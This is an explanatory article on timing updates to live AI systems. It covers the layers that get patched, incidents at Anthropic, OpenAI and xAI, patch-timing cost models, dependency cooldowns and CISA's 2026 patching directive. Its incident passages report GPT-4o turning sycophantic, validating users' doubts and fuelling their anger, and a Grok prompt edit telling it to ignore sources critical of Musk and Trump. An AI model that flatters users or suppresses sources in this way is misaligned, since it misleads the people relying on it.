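# When to update a live AI system: security patches, safety fixes, retraining and the cost of delay

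## What gets updated in a live AI system

A live AI system is an AI model together with the machines and software through which people use it. Most current systems are built around a large language model, which produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. They also include serving software that runs the model, an application such as a chat window, a set of written instructions, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. Any of these parts can prove faulty while people are using the system, and the operator must then choose when to change it. An immediate update may interrupt users or introduce a new fault, but waiting leaves the old fault in place for longer.

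Operators update live AI systems to fix software flaws, stop harmful model behaviour and replace stale knowledge. A security patch fixes a mistake in the code that an attacker could use, for instance to read other customers' conversations. A safety fix changes prompts, filters or weights to stop harmful behaviour, such as flattering a user into a bad decision or complying with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Such behaviour can occur even when all the code works as intended. Retraining, which changes the weights by further training, is the usual remedy when a model goes stale because the world has changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that has no information about the programming libraries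 released in March.

The reason for an update affects how much harm a delay does and how an operator can tell whether the update worked. The harm from an outdated model grows a little each week, whereas a software flaw may do no harm for months and then a great deal on the day an attacker learns of it. Engineers can check directly whether a patched program still accepts a malicious input. New models and prompts rarely give a clean signal of "working" or "broken", according to *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (Burns, 2025), a talk about Microsoft's Azure Copilot. Some answers get better and others worse, so engineers have to measure the change across many conversations before they know whether to keep it.

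### How operators repair each part

The lowest layer, the host, consists of the operating system, the drivers for the specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs), and the inference engine, which loads the weights and computes replies. Repairs here are ordinary software engineering. A programmer changes code or a setting, runs tests, installs the new build and restarts the engine. Engineers can undo the change by reinstalling the previous build, a step called a rollback.

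Fixing a fault in a live AI system can take less than an hour or several weeks. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026), a status report on one of its Claude models, records that the company began investigating at 14:33 on 10 January, identified the cause at 15:00 and had a fix in place at 15:16. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a slower case. On 5 August 2025, the company's servers began sending some requests to machines set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, then 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how the servers distributed traffic. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The company had taken most of the previous month to notice the problem, since early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Its checks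 before a release (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a small first group of users) had not caught it.

During severe incidents, engineers often restore service without repairing the code. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft up to February 2024. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of them, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because they have to design a code fix and then run it through the whole build-and-test pipeline. They rolled back a change in 15.2% of cases and corrected a configuration in 13.0%. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later Microsoft study, covers 156 severe incidents. About 28% needed a hotfix, an urgent repair to the software, and engineers dealt with many of the others by rerouting traffic,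 rebalancing machines or adding capacity. Both studies cover mostly outages and poor answers, so these percentages may not apply to attacks, where rerouting traffic to another machine with the same flaw doesn't help.

The application runs on top of the serving software. Its code assembles each request, keeps the conversation history and connects the model to tools such as web search or a file editor. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in this layer of the company's programming assistant. A change on 26 March 2026 was meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations left idle for an hour, but it cleared reasoning at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April. xAI, the developer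 of the Grok chatbot, responded to a faulty update in July 2025 by switching the bot off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update to code around the model had pulled in obsolete instructions and was live for 16 hours before the shutdown.

The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. Operators fix it by editing the text. The software developer Simon Willison published before-and-after versions of a ChatGPT prompt, which differ by a few sentences of plain English. No one has to reload the model, so an edit or its reversal can take effect almost at once. In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the company's chief engineer said xAI reverted the change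 "immediately" once users pointed it out.

Testing a change to a prompt takes longer than making it. Anthropic spent several weeks testing a line that limited the length of its programming assistant's replies, saw no harm in its evaluations and shipped it on 16 April 2026. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April. Settings are just as easy to change and misjudge. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the assistant did before answering to save time, but reversed the decision on 7 April after users complained.

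A safety filter is a separate classifier, usually far smaller than the model it guards. Operators can change the threshold at which it blocks a message, or retrain it on examples of a new jailbreak. Neither change alters the main model, and either can be undone by restoring the old threshold or classifier. Operators have to test both whether the filter lets harmful text through and whether it blocks innocent requests. Chen and colleagues attribute 3.8% of Microsoft's severe incidents to filters that malfunctioned in one of these ways. At Microsoft's insistence, they give repair times only in normalised units, not in hours.

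The weights take the most work to update. Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, and conversations with users don't change the frozen weights. Test results therefore apply to the live model only until the next update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the routine for updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company trained a candidate model further on ideal answers and on ratings of its replies, ran automated evaluations and safety tests, had experts talk to it, and compared it with the old model on a small number of users. It released five major updates in GPT-4o's first year, about one every ten weeks.

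OpenAI began rolling out the last of these on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, even validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the measurements looked good. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the part it could change fastest, which reduced much of the harm. The fault was in the weights, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous ones. That took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

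Finding the faulty part can take longer than fixing it. Complaints about Claude in August 2025 suggested that the model had got worse, but its weights had not changed. At Microsoft, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. The same symptom could have several causes. Gibberish in a reply, for example, sometimes came from a worn-out GPU.

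### Who can deploy the fix

A provider that hosts its own model controls every part of it. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night without asking its users.

Amazon and Google resell Claude through their own clouds, Bedrock and Vertex AI, so updating it there involves a second company. Anthropic's fix for the misdirected requests of August 2025 reached its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, 12 days after the first deployment, and Bedrock by 18 September, after 14 days. Because the resold versions are separate, two other faults that Anthropic introduced that August never affected them.

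Customers of a reseller may also have a say. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets customers on its standard plans choose among update policies. A deployment can move to each new default version automatically, move only when its current version retires, or never move and stop working at retirement. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026), the company's support forum, customers get notice before a new version becomes the default. A business that has tested its product against one version has good reason to stay on it, but it also keeps that version's faults until retirement unless the provider repairs them within the version.

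When someone downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own machines, the developer can publish corrected weights and the programmers who maintain the inference engine can publish a patch, but only the user can install them. The developer also can't enforce a retirement date for the old version. The user may not install a fix because they haven't heard of the flaw, prefer the old behaviour, or removed the safety filter on purpose.

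### Replacing a model without stopping the service

Providers can often replace a hosted model while people are using it, because the service consists of many identical copies. The provider starts copies of the new version on spare GPUs and directs new requests to them once they are ready. The old copies finish their current requests and shut down. If the new version has problems, the provider sends traffic back to the old one. Many providers use a staged rollout, which starts with a small share of traffic and expands if the measured results remain acceptable.

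The first constraint on an update is hardware. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on faster loading, notes that a new copy cannot answer anything until all of its weights are in GPU memory. In *ModelLess* (2026), Shi, Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.2, a large model, took 244 to 277 seconds to start from nothing on eight GPUs at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The old and new copies also cannot simply share GPUs. According to *ShuntServe* (2026), each process in existing engines loads its own weights and reserves its own working space, so two on the same hardware run out of memory. *ShuntServe* solves this by having both processes read from a common store of weights. That works for a patch to the engine, but retraining produces a second set of weights, and the memory has to hold both.

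Suppose a provider runs 100 copies and has spare GPUs for ten. It can replace ten at a time. Each round takes four and a half minutes, so replacing all 100 takes 45 minutes, plus the time the old copies need to finish their work. With spare GPUs for 100, it could replace them all in one round, but half its hardware would sit idle on ordinary days.

Keeping an old version ready for a rollback ties up hardware too. Shi and colleagues studied about 1,000 little-used services that held about 4,000 GPUs. Roughly 3,000 of those GPUs belonged to services with no traffic, which the platform kept deployed for rollbacks and later tests. The study selected services with few requests, so the share of idle GPUs can't be used as an estimate for a whole fleet. Their system moves an idle model's weights into the host computer's ordinary memory and brings them back in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds. They built it to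 lend idle GPUs to other jobs, but it should work equally well for a previous version on standby.

Replacing a running copy also loses its cache, the intermediate results it stores for each conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every reply. Shi and colleagues measured the time to rebuild this cache at about 0.5 seconds for a text of 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), 6 seconds for 32,000 and 62 seconds for 128,000. *OServe* (2026) describes how to avoid this rebuilding when both copies run the same model. Short requests finish on the old copy, and the system moves the caches of long ones to the new copy. This doesn't work after retraining, because the stored results came from the old weights.

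Long-running agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, are the hardest to update because an update may arrive mid-task, and new code can break a task that began under the old code. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not move every agent in its multi-agent research system to a new version at the same time. It ran both versions together and gradually shifted traffic to the new one, a practice called rainbow deployment. It also saved checkpoints so that an agent could resume after an error rather than start again. Gradual rollout makes sense for a routine improvement, but with a security patch, the old version stays open to attack until its last task finishes, unless the operator ends that task early.

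### The dates in a flaw's life

Six dates matter for timing: when someone finds the flaw, when they report it, when a fix is ready, when the flaw becomes public, when an attacker first exploits it, and when the fix is on every affected system. These events can happen in a different order. In a hypothetical case, a hosting provider, a cloud reseller and many people with downloaded weights all use an open-source inference engine that has a flaw.

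| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher finds the flaw |
| 4 March | She reports it to the engine's maintainers |
| 20 March | The maintainers have a tested fix |
| 24 March | They release the patch and make the flaw public |
| 25 March | The hosting provider finishes updating |
| 27 March | An attacker exploits the flaw for the first time |
| 2 April | The reseller finishes updating |
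| 30 April | The last user with downloaded weights installs the patch |

The exposure window is the time between a flaw becoming usable by attackers and the fix reaching every affected system. If nobody else knew of this flaw before the announcement, the window opened on 24 March and closed 37 days later, on 30 April. Each operator also had its own window, which lasted one day for the provider, nine for the reseller and up to 37 for people running downloaded weights. The time to exploit, counted from the patch's release to the first known attack, was three days. The provider had applied the fix by then, but the reseller remained vulnerable for another six days.

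Suppose an attacker had found the flaw independently and used it on 10 March. It would be a zero-day, a flaw exploited before any patch exists, with a time to exploit of minus 14 days. Every window would open two weeks earlier. The provider's window would grow from one day to 15, and its engineers could not have shortened the first 14 days because the patch was not available until 24 March.

The time between a flaw's disclosure and its patch depends on the people writing the patch. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, studied flaws in five open-source programs and found that this took 52 days on average. Developers patched 43.4% of the flaws within a week but took more than 30 days to patch 33.3%. Detailed bug reports survived for 21 of the flaws, nine of which took two to six attempts to fix correctly. For one flaw in a file server, 96 days passed between the first and last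 attempts. These figures predate AI coding tools and may overstate the delay today, but developers still have to diagnose a flaw, write a fix and test it.

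## Calculating the best time to update

Once a patch is ready, the operator must choose when to install it. Waiting leaves the flaw open, but within a few weeks other users will often have found any fault in the patch. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) showed how to calculate the best time to install a patch in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. They wrote it after the worms Code Red and Nimda, self-spreading programs that raised doubts about whether administrators could patch fast enough to stop them.

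### The 2002 model

The model compares two expected costs on each day t after the patch's release. The first, the expected cost of patching on day t, is the cost of installing the patch plus the cost of recovering from a faulty patch multiplied by p_fail(t), the probability that the patch is faulty. A patch is sound or faulty from the day the vendor releases it, but users discover faults only by running it, so p_fail(t) falls as the patch ages and no one reports a problem.

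If the operator has not patched by day t, its expected cost is the chance of a breach, p_breach(t), times the cost of recovering from one. This chance rises as word of the flaw spreads and attack tools circulate. Vendors were already automating installation in 2002, so Beattie and colleagues drop the cost of the work and arrive at a short rule. Patch on the first day when

p_fail(t) × recovery cost ≤ p_breach(t) × breach cost

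Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a breach costs ten times as much as a faulty patch, the operator should patch once p_fail(t) is no more than ten times p_breach(t). The paper expects a breach to cost more in most cases. A faulty patch may only require a reinstallation, whereas after a break-in someone has to rescue the data, wipe the machine, rebuild it and work out what the intruder did. The paper allows for exceptions, such as a patch that corrupts files for a year before anyone notices.

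The estimate of p_fail(t) is based on 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch to assess. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches, or 18%. Half of these 20 faults came to light within 17.5 days of the patch's release, but the average was 64 days because a few took much longer, up to 500 days. In 16 of the 20 cases, the vendor issued a new patch on the day it announced the fault, so users who waited usually got a replacement as well as a warning. Three of the replacements were also faulty.

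Twenty faults is a small sample, and a revised patch may never have crashed anyone's machine. One Microsoft patch did no harm until it clashed with a larger update released four months later, but Beattie and colleagues counted it as bad from the start. They may also have missed some revisions, which would make patches look safer than they were.

The authors had no comparable data for p_breach(t), because many victims never reported attacks and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable. The best evidence came from the Honeynet Project, which put deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet and found that some lasted only a few days. They therefore advise administrators to estimate their own risk or, if they can't, to patch at 10 or 30 days, the two points where the curve of problems resolved over time bends.

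The advice to wait 10 or 30 days is weaker than the model behind it because it does not account for attackers. An online gambling site and a server holding a collection of CD-ROMs would wait equally long, although the paper uses them as examples of sites with very different potential losses. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares policies that rely on a single measure, such as elapsed time or the severity of the flaw. It finds that some are never optimal and that there may be no single policy that suits every system.

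### Why the crossing point is not the cheapest day

The total expected loss is the sum of the two cost curves, and it is lowest when one curve falls as fast as the other rises. This is generally not the day on which the curves cross, which Beattie and colleagues recommend "because it minimizes the total risk of loss". The curves can be equally high on a day when one is changing much faster than the other. An operator should wait another day only if letting others find faults that day saves it more than the delay adds in expected breach losses.

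An example with assumed costs shows how far apart the two answers can be. A breach costs 1,000,000 and recovery from a faulty patch costs 100,000. The patch has an 18% chance of being faulty, and half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days. The exploitation rate is 1%, which means that a system that has not yet been exploited has a 1% chance of being exploited each day.

Installing the patch at once has an expected cost of 18% of 100,000, or 18,000. Over the next day, other users would find about 3.9% of the faults, so waiting a day would save about 700. It would also add a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000, which is an expected loss of 10,000. Waiting a second day would save even less because fewer faults would be left to find. The operator should therefore patch immediately, but under the crossing rule it would wait 1.7 days. By then the expected cost of installing the patch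 and the expected loss from waiting are each about 16,800, and their total is nearly double the cost of patching at once.

At an exploitation rate of 0.01% a day, the first day of waiting still saves 700 and costs 100. The daily saving shrinks as faults are found. The crossing rule sets the patch date at day 39, but waiting another day would still save about 150. The cheapest time to patch is about day 50, when the daily saving falls to 100 and equals the cost of waiting.

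| Exploitation rate | Crossing rule | Expected total cost | Cheapest time | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a day | 1.7 days | 33,700 | At once | 18,000 |
| 0.1% a day | 11.5 days | 22,800 | At once | 18,000 |
| 0.01% a day | 39 days | 7,700 | 50 days | 7,500 |

The general formula needs five quantities. Let q be the chance that the patch is faulty, R the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, B the cost of a breach, λ the exploitation rate and m the daily rate at which faults come to light. A median of 17.5 days makes m equal to 0.0396. The expected total cost of patching on day t is then

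qR × e^(−mt) + B × (1 − e^(−λt))

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the cheapest day:

t = ln(mqR ÷ λB) ÷ (m − λ)

The formula applies when λB, the breach loss expected on the first day, is smaller than mqR, the first day's saving, and m is larger than λ. When a breach costs more than a faulty patch and λB is at least as large as mqR, patching at once costs least. With the costs in the example, the threshold is an exploitation rate of about 0.07% a day, or one chance in 1,400. An operator who is confident that the true rate is higher doesn't need to know it exactly, because patching at once costs least whether the rate is 0.1% or 5%.

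An operator that follows the crossing rule can update too early or too late. On the crossing day, day t, the accumulated breach risk equals the remaining risk from the patch. When the exploitation rate is low, the accumulated risk is roughly t days' worth of breach loss, and one more day of waiting removes about a twenty-fifth of the patch risk (m is close to 1/25). That day therefore removes about t/25 times as much risk as it adds. If the curves cross before day 25, the operator has already waited too long, and if they cross later, it should keep waiting.

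The rule also never leads to patching on day zero unless the patch is certain to be sound, because the accumulated chance of a breach is still zero then. Beattie and colleagues describe immediate patching as an end point of their model, suited to sites that face a very high risk and can test patches themselves, but their rule only gets closer to that point as the risk grows.

The cost of installation also distorts the crossing rule. If installation costs 5,000, the crossing point at a 1% exploitation rate moves from 1.7 to 2.2 days. But the operator pays the 5,000 no matter when it patches, so this cost is no reason to delay unless the work becomes cheaper later.

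The example simplifies both curves. Its faults are discovered after 25 days on average, compared with 64 in the real sample, so it leaves out some very late discoveries. Real exploitation rates also change over time, often rising once attackers have studied the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers develop exploits very quickly after disclosure, which would make the breach curve steeper. Even when the rate rises, the operator can still compare costs day by day and update on the first day when waiting another day would cost more than it saves.

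### Waiting because emergencies cost more

An operator may have reason to wait even if every patch is sound. Planned updates are usually cheaper than emergency ones, and one planned session can include several fixes. In 2012 Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, modelled the choice between patching on a regular schedule and patching out of cycle. Their organisation has targets for confidentiality (keeping data from outsiders), availability (keeping the service running) and spending on security. It tries to minimise

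w1 × (confidentiality gap)² + w2 × (availability gap)² + w3 × (spending gap)²

Each gap is the distance from a target, and the weights w1, w2 and w3 reflect the organisation's priorities. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of four points counts as much as four gaps of two points each.

In the model, patches arrive at random, and each one signals a flaw that lowers confidentiality and availability until the organisation installs the patch. Managers choose how many regular update days to have in the year, then decide whether any patch is urgent enough to install between them at extra cost. The best policies were found by simulating a year many times.

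They compared a military organisation with a financial firm. For network equipment, they gave confidentiality a weight of 0.9 for the military and 0.5 for the firm. For both, availability had a weight of 0.5 and spending 0.1. Suppose a flaw lowers confidentiality by four points and an emergency patch would put spending ten points over target. Leaving the flaw open adds 14.4 to the military's loss and 8 to the firm's, while the overspend would add 10 to either. On those two terms alone, the military should patch now and the firm should wait for its next update day.

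The simulations followed the same pattern. When an out-of-cycle patch cost three times as much as a regular one, the longest wait for a network patch was half a day for the military and 3.5 days for the firm. For patches to client machines, such as staff computers, the longest wait was six days for the military and ten for the firm. Client flaws were more frequent in the model, but each did less damage.

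Ioannidis and colleagues based these settings on conversations with practitioners, so the waits are illustrations, not measurements. Their model still shows how two well-run organisations could reasonably patch the same flaw on different days. An AI provider could use it by counting disruption from updating at a busy hour as part of the extra cost of not waiting.

### Learning from other people's updates

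In the 2002 model, waiting reduces the risk of installing a faulty patch only because other people install it first. Beattie and colleagues say in a footnote that their advice "would become much less effective" if everyone followed it, though they did not expect that to happen.

In the earlier example, suppose that nine in ten of the people who would have installed the patch early decide to wait, and that faults are found a tenth as fast as a result. A day's delay now saves about 70 instead of 700, but it still costs 100 at an exploitation rate of 0.01% a day. The best time to install the patch therefore moves from day 50 to day zero.

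Programmers now have the same argument about "cooldowns", settings that make an automatic updating tool ignore a new release for a few days in case an attacker has hidden malicious code in it. Willison (2026) returned to the idea in *24th March 2026*, on the day of an attack on LiteLLM, a program that applications use to reach AI models. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied popular projects that use Dependabot, an updating tool from the code-hosting company GitHub. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. GitHub made three days the default in July 2026, according to its *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

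In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait to update are using everyone else as unpaid testers, because someone has to be hacked by a malicious release before others can learn to avoid it. He proposes that the central registries hold every release for a few days while scanners and volunteers inspect it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds packages for two to ten days before moving them into its testing edition.

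Paterson's objection applies more strongly to ordinary defects, the kind Beattie and colleagues had in mind, than to malicious code. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attack in September 2025 in which malicious versions of widely used packages were available for about two hours before the registry removed them. Researchers and automated scanners can find some malicious code by reading it, even if every user waits three days. But a patch that clashes with an unusual configuration may look fine until someone runs it.

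GitHub does not apply its three-day delay to security updates. Malicious releases are usually discovered within hours, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early. A security update closes a flaw that attackers can already read about. Both are reasons not to wait long before patching an exposed system.

When a provider updates its own model, nobody else has tried the new version first, so m is zero in the formula. OpenAI could have held back its sycophantic GPT-4o update for 17 days without learning anything from other users. Each idle day adds harm from the old model and brings no benefit. Business customers who can stay on the old version for a while are in a different position, because they can see how the new one works for other people.

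A provider can still learn about an update by testing it, and the saving from a day's delay then depends on how many faults the tests find. Suppose the update has an 18% chance of a fault costing 100,000, and another week of evaluation would catch a third of such faults. Ignoring the cost of the tests, the week saves an expected 6,000, so waiting is worthwhile if the old version does less than about 860 of harm a day. Developers who write security patches face a similar choice. *When should a security patch be released?*, from Hiroshima University, describes a model that adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking a patch, then finds the release time with the lowest total, which is not always the earliest.

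### Harm to people outside the calculation

Beattie and colleagues count the operator's staff time and lost business. A flaw in an AI service can also expose customers' conversations or help a user harm someone else, and much of that damage may never appear in the provider's accounts.

Including other people's losses can change the best time to update. At an exploitation rate of 0.01% a day, an operator who would lose 1,000,000 in a breach should wait 50 days. If the breach would also cost other people 1,000,000, the best wait for everyone combined is 32 days. If it would cost them 9,000,000, the operator should update at once. An operator that counts only its own costs would wait 50 days in all three cases, because those costs are the same.

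The calculation should also include the losses that faulty updates cause outsiders, such as an outage that may stop thousands of businesses from working. If counting outsiders multiplies the losses from a breach and from a faulty update by the same factor, the best day to update does not change. It moves earlier only if outsiders bear a larger share of the harm from a breach than from a faulty update. That is plausible for a flaw that leaks private data, but less obvious for a change to a model's behaviour.

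Ioannidis and colleagues cite economic research on the resulting gap between private and public interests. August and Tunca studied users whose failure to patch harms other users. Vendors can reward prompt patching, but no single scheme suits every kind of software. Arora, Telang and Xu found that an unregulated vendor releases patches less often than would be best for society.

Some losses are also permanent. The 2002 model includes a cost for recovering from a breach, but an operator cannot undo the theft of model weights or make a leaked conversation private again. A provider can usually reverse a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This difference favours updating early. The argument is weaker when the update itself could do lasting damage, for example by corrupting data or by leading the model to give a vulnerable person dangerous advice, which they might act on before the provider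 rolls it back.

An operator that cannot put a price on a permanent loss can instead set a limit on its probability. If it will accept at most a 0.1% chance of that loss and the exploitation rate is 0.01% a day, it has ten days to update, even if the cost calculation would allow 50.

A security breach may never happen, but a model that responds badly to people in distress does so in some share of conversations every day. For this kind of harmful behaviour, the daily harm h replaces the expected breach loss, and the provider should keep testing a fix only while another day of testing prevents more harm than h. The provider can estimate h by sampling conversations, which is easier than guessing when an attacker will strike.

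ChatGPT has so many users that even rare failures add up quickly. OpenAI roughly estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million out of about 800 million, show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the change reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%.

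Those estimates do not measure how many people received a bad response or were harmed by one. Suppose one in 20 of the 1.2 million, or 60,000 people, received a bad response each week under the old model. A fix as effective as OpenAI reports would spare 39,000 to 48,000 of them, so each day of delay would leave roughly 5,600 to 6,900 more people with a bad response. Another day of testing would be justified if it had, say, a one in ten chance of catching a fault that would otherwise give 100,000 people an equally bad response, because it would spare 10,000 people on average.

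## The case for updating at once, within deadlines set by risk

A large organisation can have thousands of unpatched flaws at once and cannot realistically estimate an exploitation rate for each. Advocates of rapid updating propose a simpler policy of fixing the few most dangerous flaws as soon as a patch exists and letting most of the others wait.

Supporters of updating at once argue that after a patch is released, each further hour of exposure is the operator's own choice. Before then, the operator may have no remedy short of switching the system off. Attackers also learn from the release that there is a flaw to look for, so the risk may rise just as the operator becomes able to end it. In the earlier example, updating at once was cheapest whenever the exploitation rate exceeded about 0.07% a day. If attackers are already using the same flaw to break into other organisations, an operator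 needs a good reason to assume that its own exposed servers face a lower rate.

Attackers can move quickly. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, announced two serious flaws. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that the network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. Most attempts fail, however. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October.

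The argument for letting other flaws wait is that staff time is limited. An engineer who spends the day patching an internal print server can't spend it patching the firewall. If managers call every update urgent, dangerous flaws wait in the same queue as harmless ones.

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) tests both parts of the argument against past attacks. The researchers collected 350 campaigns from 2008 to 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that often work for states. Most of the campaigns used flaws that were already public. The researchers compared the dates of the attacks with the release dates of updates for common desktop programs, then worked out how an organisation would have fared under different update strategies.

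An organisation that delayed each update by a month had 4.9 times the odds of compromise of one that updated immediately. With a three-month delay, the odds were 9.1 times as high. Between 14% and 33% of attacks would have succeeded even if the organisation had updated immediately. Di Tizio and colleagues also examined a reactive strategy of installing only the updates that fix publicly known flaws. An organisation following it installed 12% of all updates, and its odds of compromise were not significantly different from those of one that installed every update.

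These results support updating quickly and selectively, but the shortest delay studied was a month, so they can't show whether waiting three days is much safer than waiting ten. The data also cover only attacks that someone detected and reported.

### How CISA sets its deadlines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made this position official policy on 10 June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to civilian federal agencies. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for the change, since attackers who use it may strike sooner after a patch is released.

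The directive replaced two older ones. BOD 19-02 gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems, according to Automox, which sells patching software. In 2021, BOD 22-01 created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and generally gave agencies about two weeks to fix each one. It carried no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

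Under the new directive, an agency answers four questions about each flaw. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the definitions:

- Can unauthenticated or untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network? Its physical location doesn't matter.
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
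- Would a successful attack give total control of the software, or disclose all the information on the system? Anything less counts as partial control.

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, so the agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. If it can't tell, it must assume that the system is. The answers determine the deadline:

| | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
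|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and in KEV | 14 days | 3 days + compromise check | 3 days | 3 days + compromise check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + compromise check |
| Exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Neither | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

A flaw must be fixed within three days if it meets at least three of the four criteria, and total control counts as one of them. Several early accounts mention three days only for flaws that meet all four. An agency that relied on those accounts could give itself 14 days for a fix that is due in three.

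The deadlines run in calendar days, including weekends and holidays, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). Automox says the period starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. If a flaw can be exploited automatically, gives an attacker total control and is not in the KEV catalog, taking the server off the public internet extends the deadline from three days to 60. If the same flaw is in the catalog, the agency still has only three days.

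The PHP flaws show how a listing can shorten a deadline. They could give an attacker control of a web server, but CrowdStrike thought a single attack was unlikely to work on every installation. An agency that therefore classed them as not automatable would have had 14 days to patch an exposed server. When CISA listed the flaws on 26 October, the deadline became 29 October, and the agency also had to check for intruders.

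Exposure, KEV listing and automation are rough evidence of the exploitation rate, and the degree of control is rough evidence of how much harm a breach would do. The table does not account for the chance that the patch is faulty. It also leaves out what the system is used for, so a server holding tax records can have the same deadline as one that publishes a canteen menu. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, lists importance to the organisation's mission among the usual inputs to SSVC, the wider method behind CISA's table.

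CISA also acknowledges that the directive protects the edge of a network more than its interior. Faster patching does little to stop intruders who are already inside. They tend to use stolen passwords and badly configured systems instead of software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026).

### Checking whether an attacker got in first

CISA warns that a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Federal civilian agencies must therefore look for signs of a break-in when a flaw is in the KEV catalog, gives an attacker total control and has a three-day deadline.

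Because of this check, even agencies that update "at once" to fix the most dangerous flaws should first spend a few hours collecting evidence. Restarting a machine erases its memory, which may hold the best evidence of an intrusion. CISA's guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, gives agencies two hours from the KEV listing to decide whether they need to investigate. If they do, they should spend the rest of the first day saving the evidence and then applying the patch. They analyse the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third.

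An attack on Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that gives staff remote access to an office network, shows why the check is necessary. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reports that in early October 2026, investigators found that an attacker had broken into a fully patched device. The manufacturer's scanning tool could not detect the activity. An agency that met every deadline and ran that tool could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

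IANS Research finds the directive vague about how thorough the check must be, and expects most agencies to search their logs for known signs of the attack. CISA officials told The Record that the analysis will be new to some agencies, and CISA has offered to help with it.

### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

CISA's main evidence that the policy is workable comes from one large civilian agency, which it has not named. Only 1% of the agency's "vulnerability instances" fell into the three-day tier, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, therefore hopes the directive will not create extra work overall.

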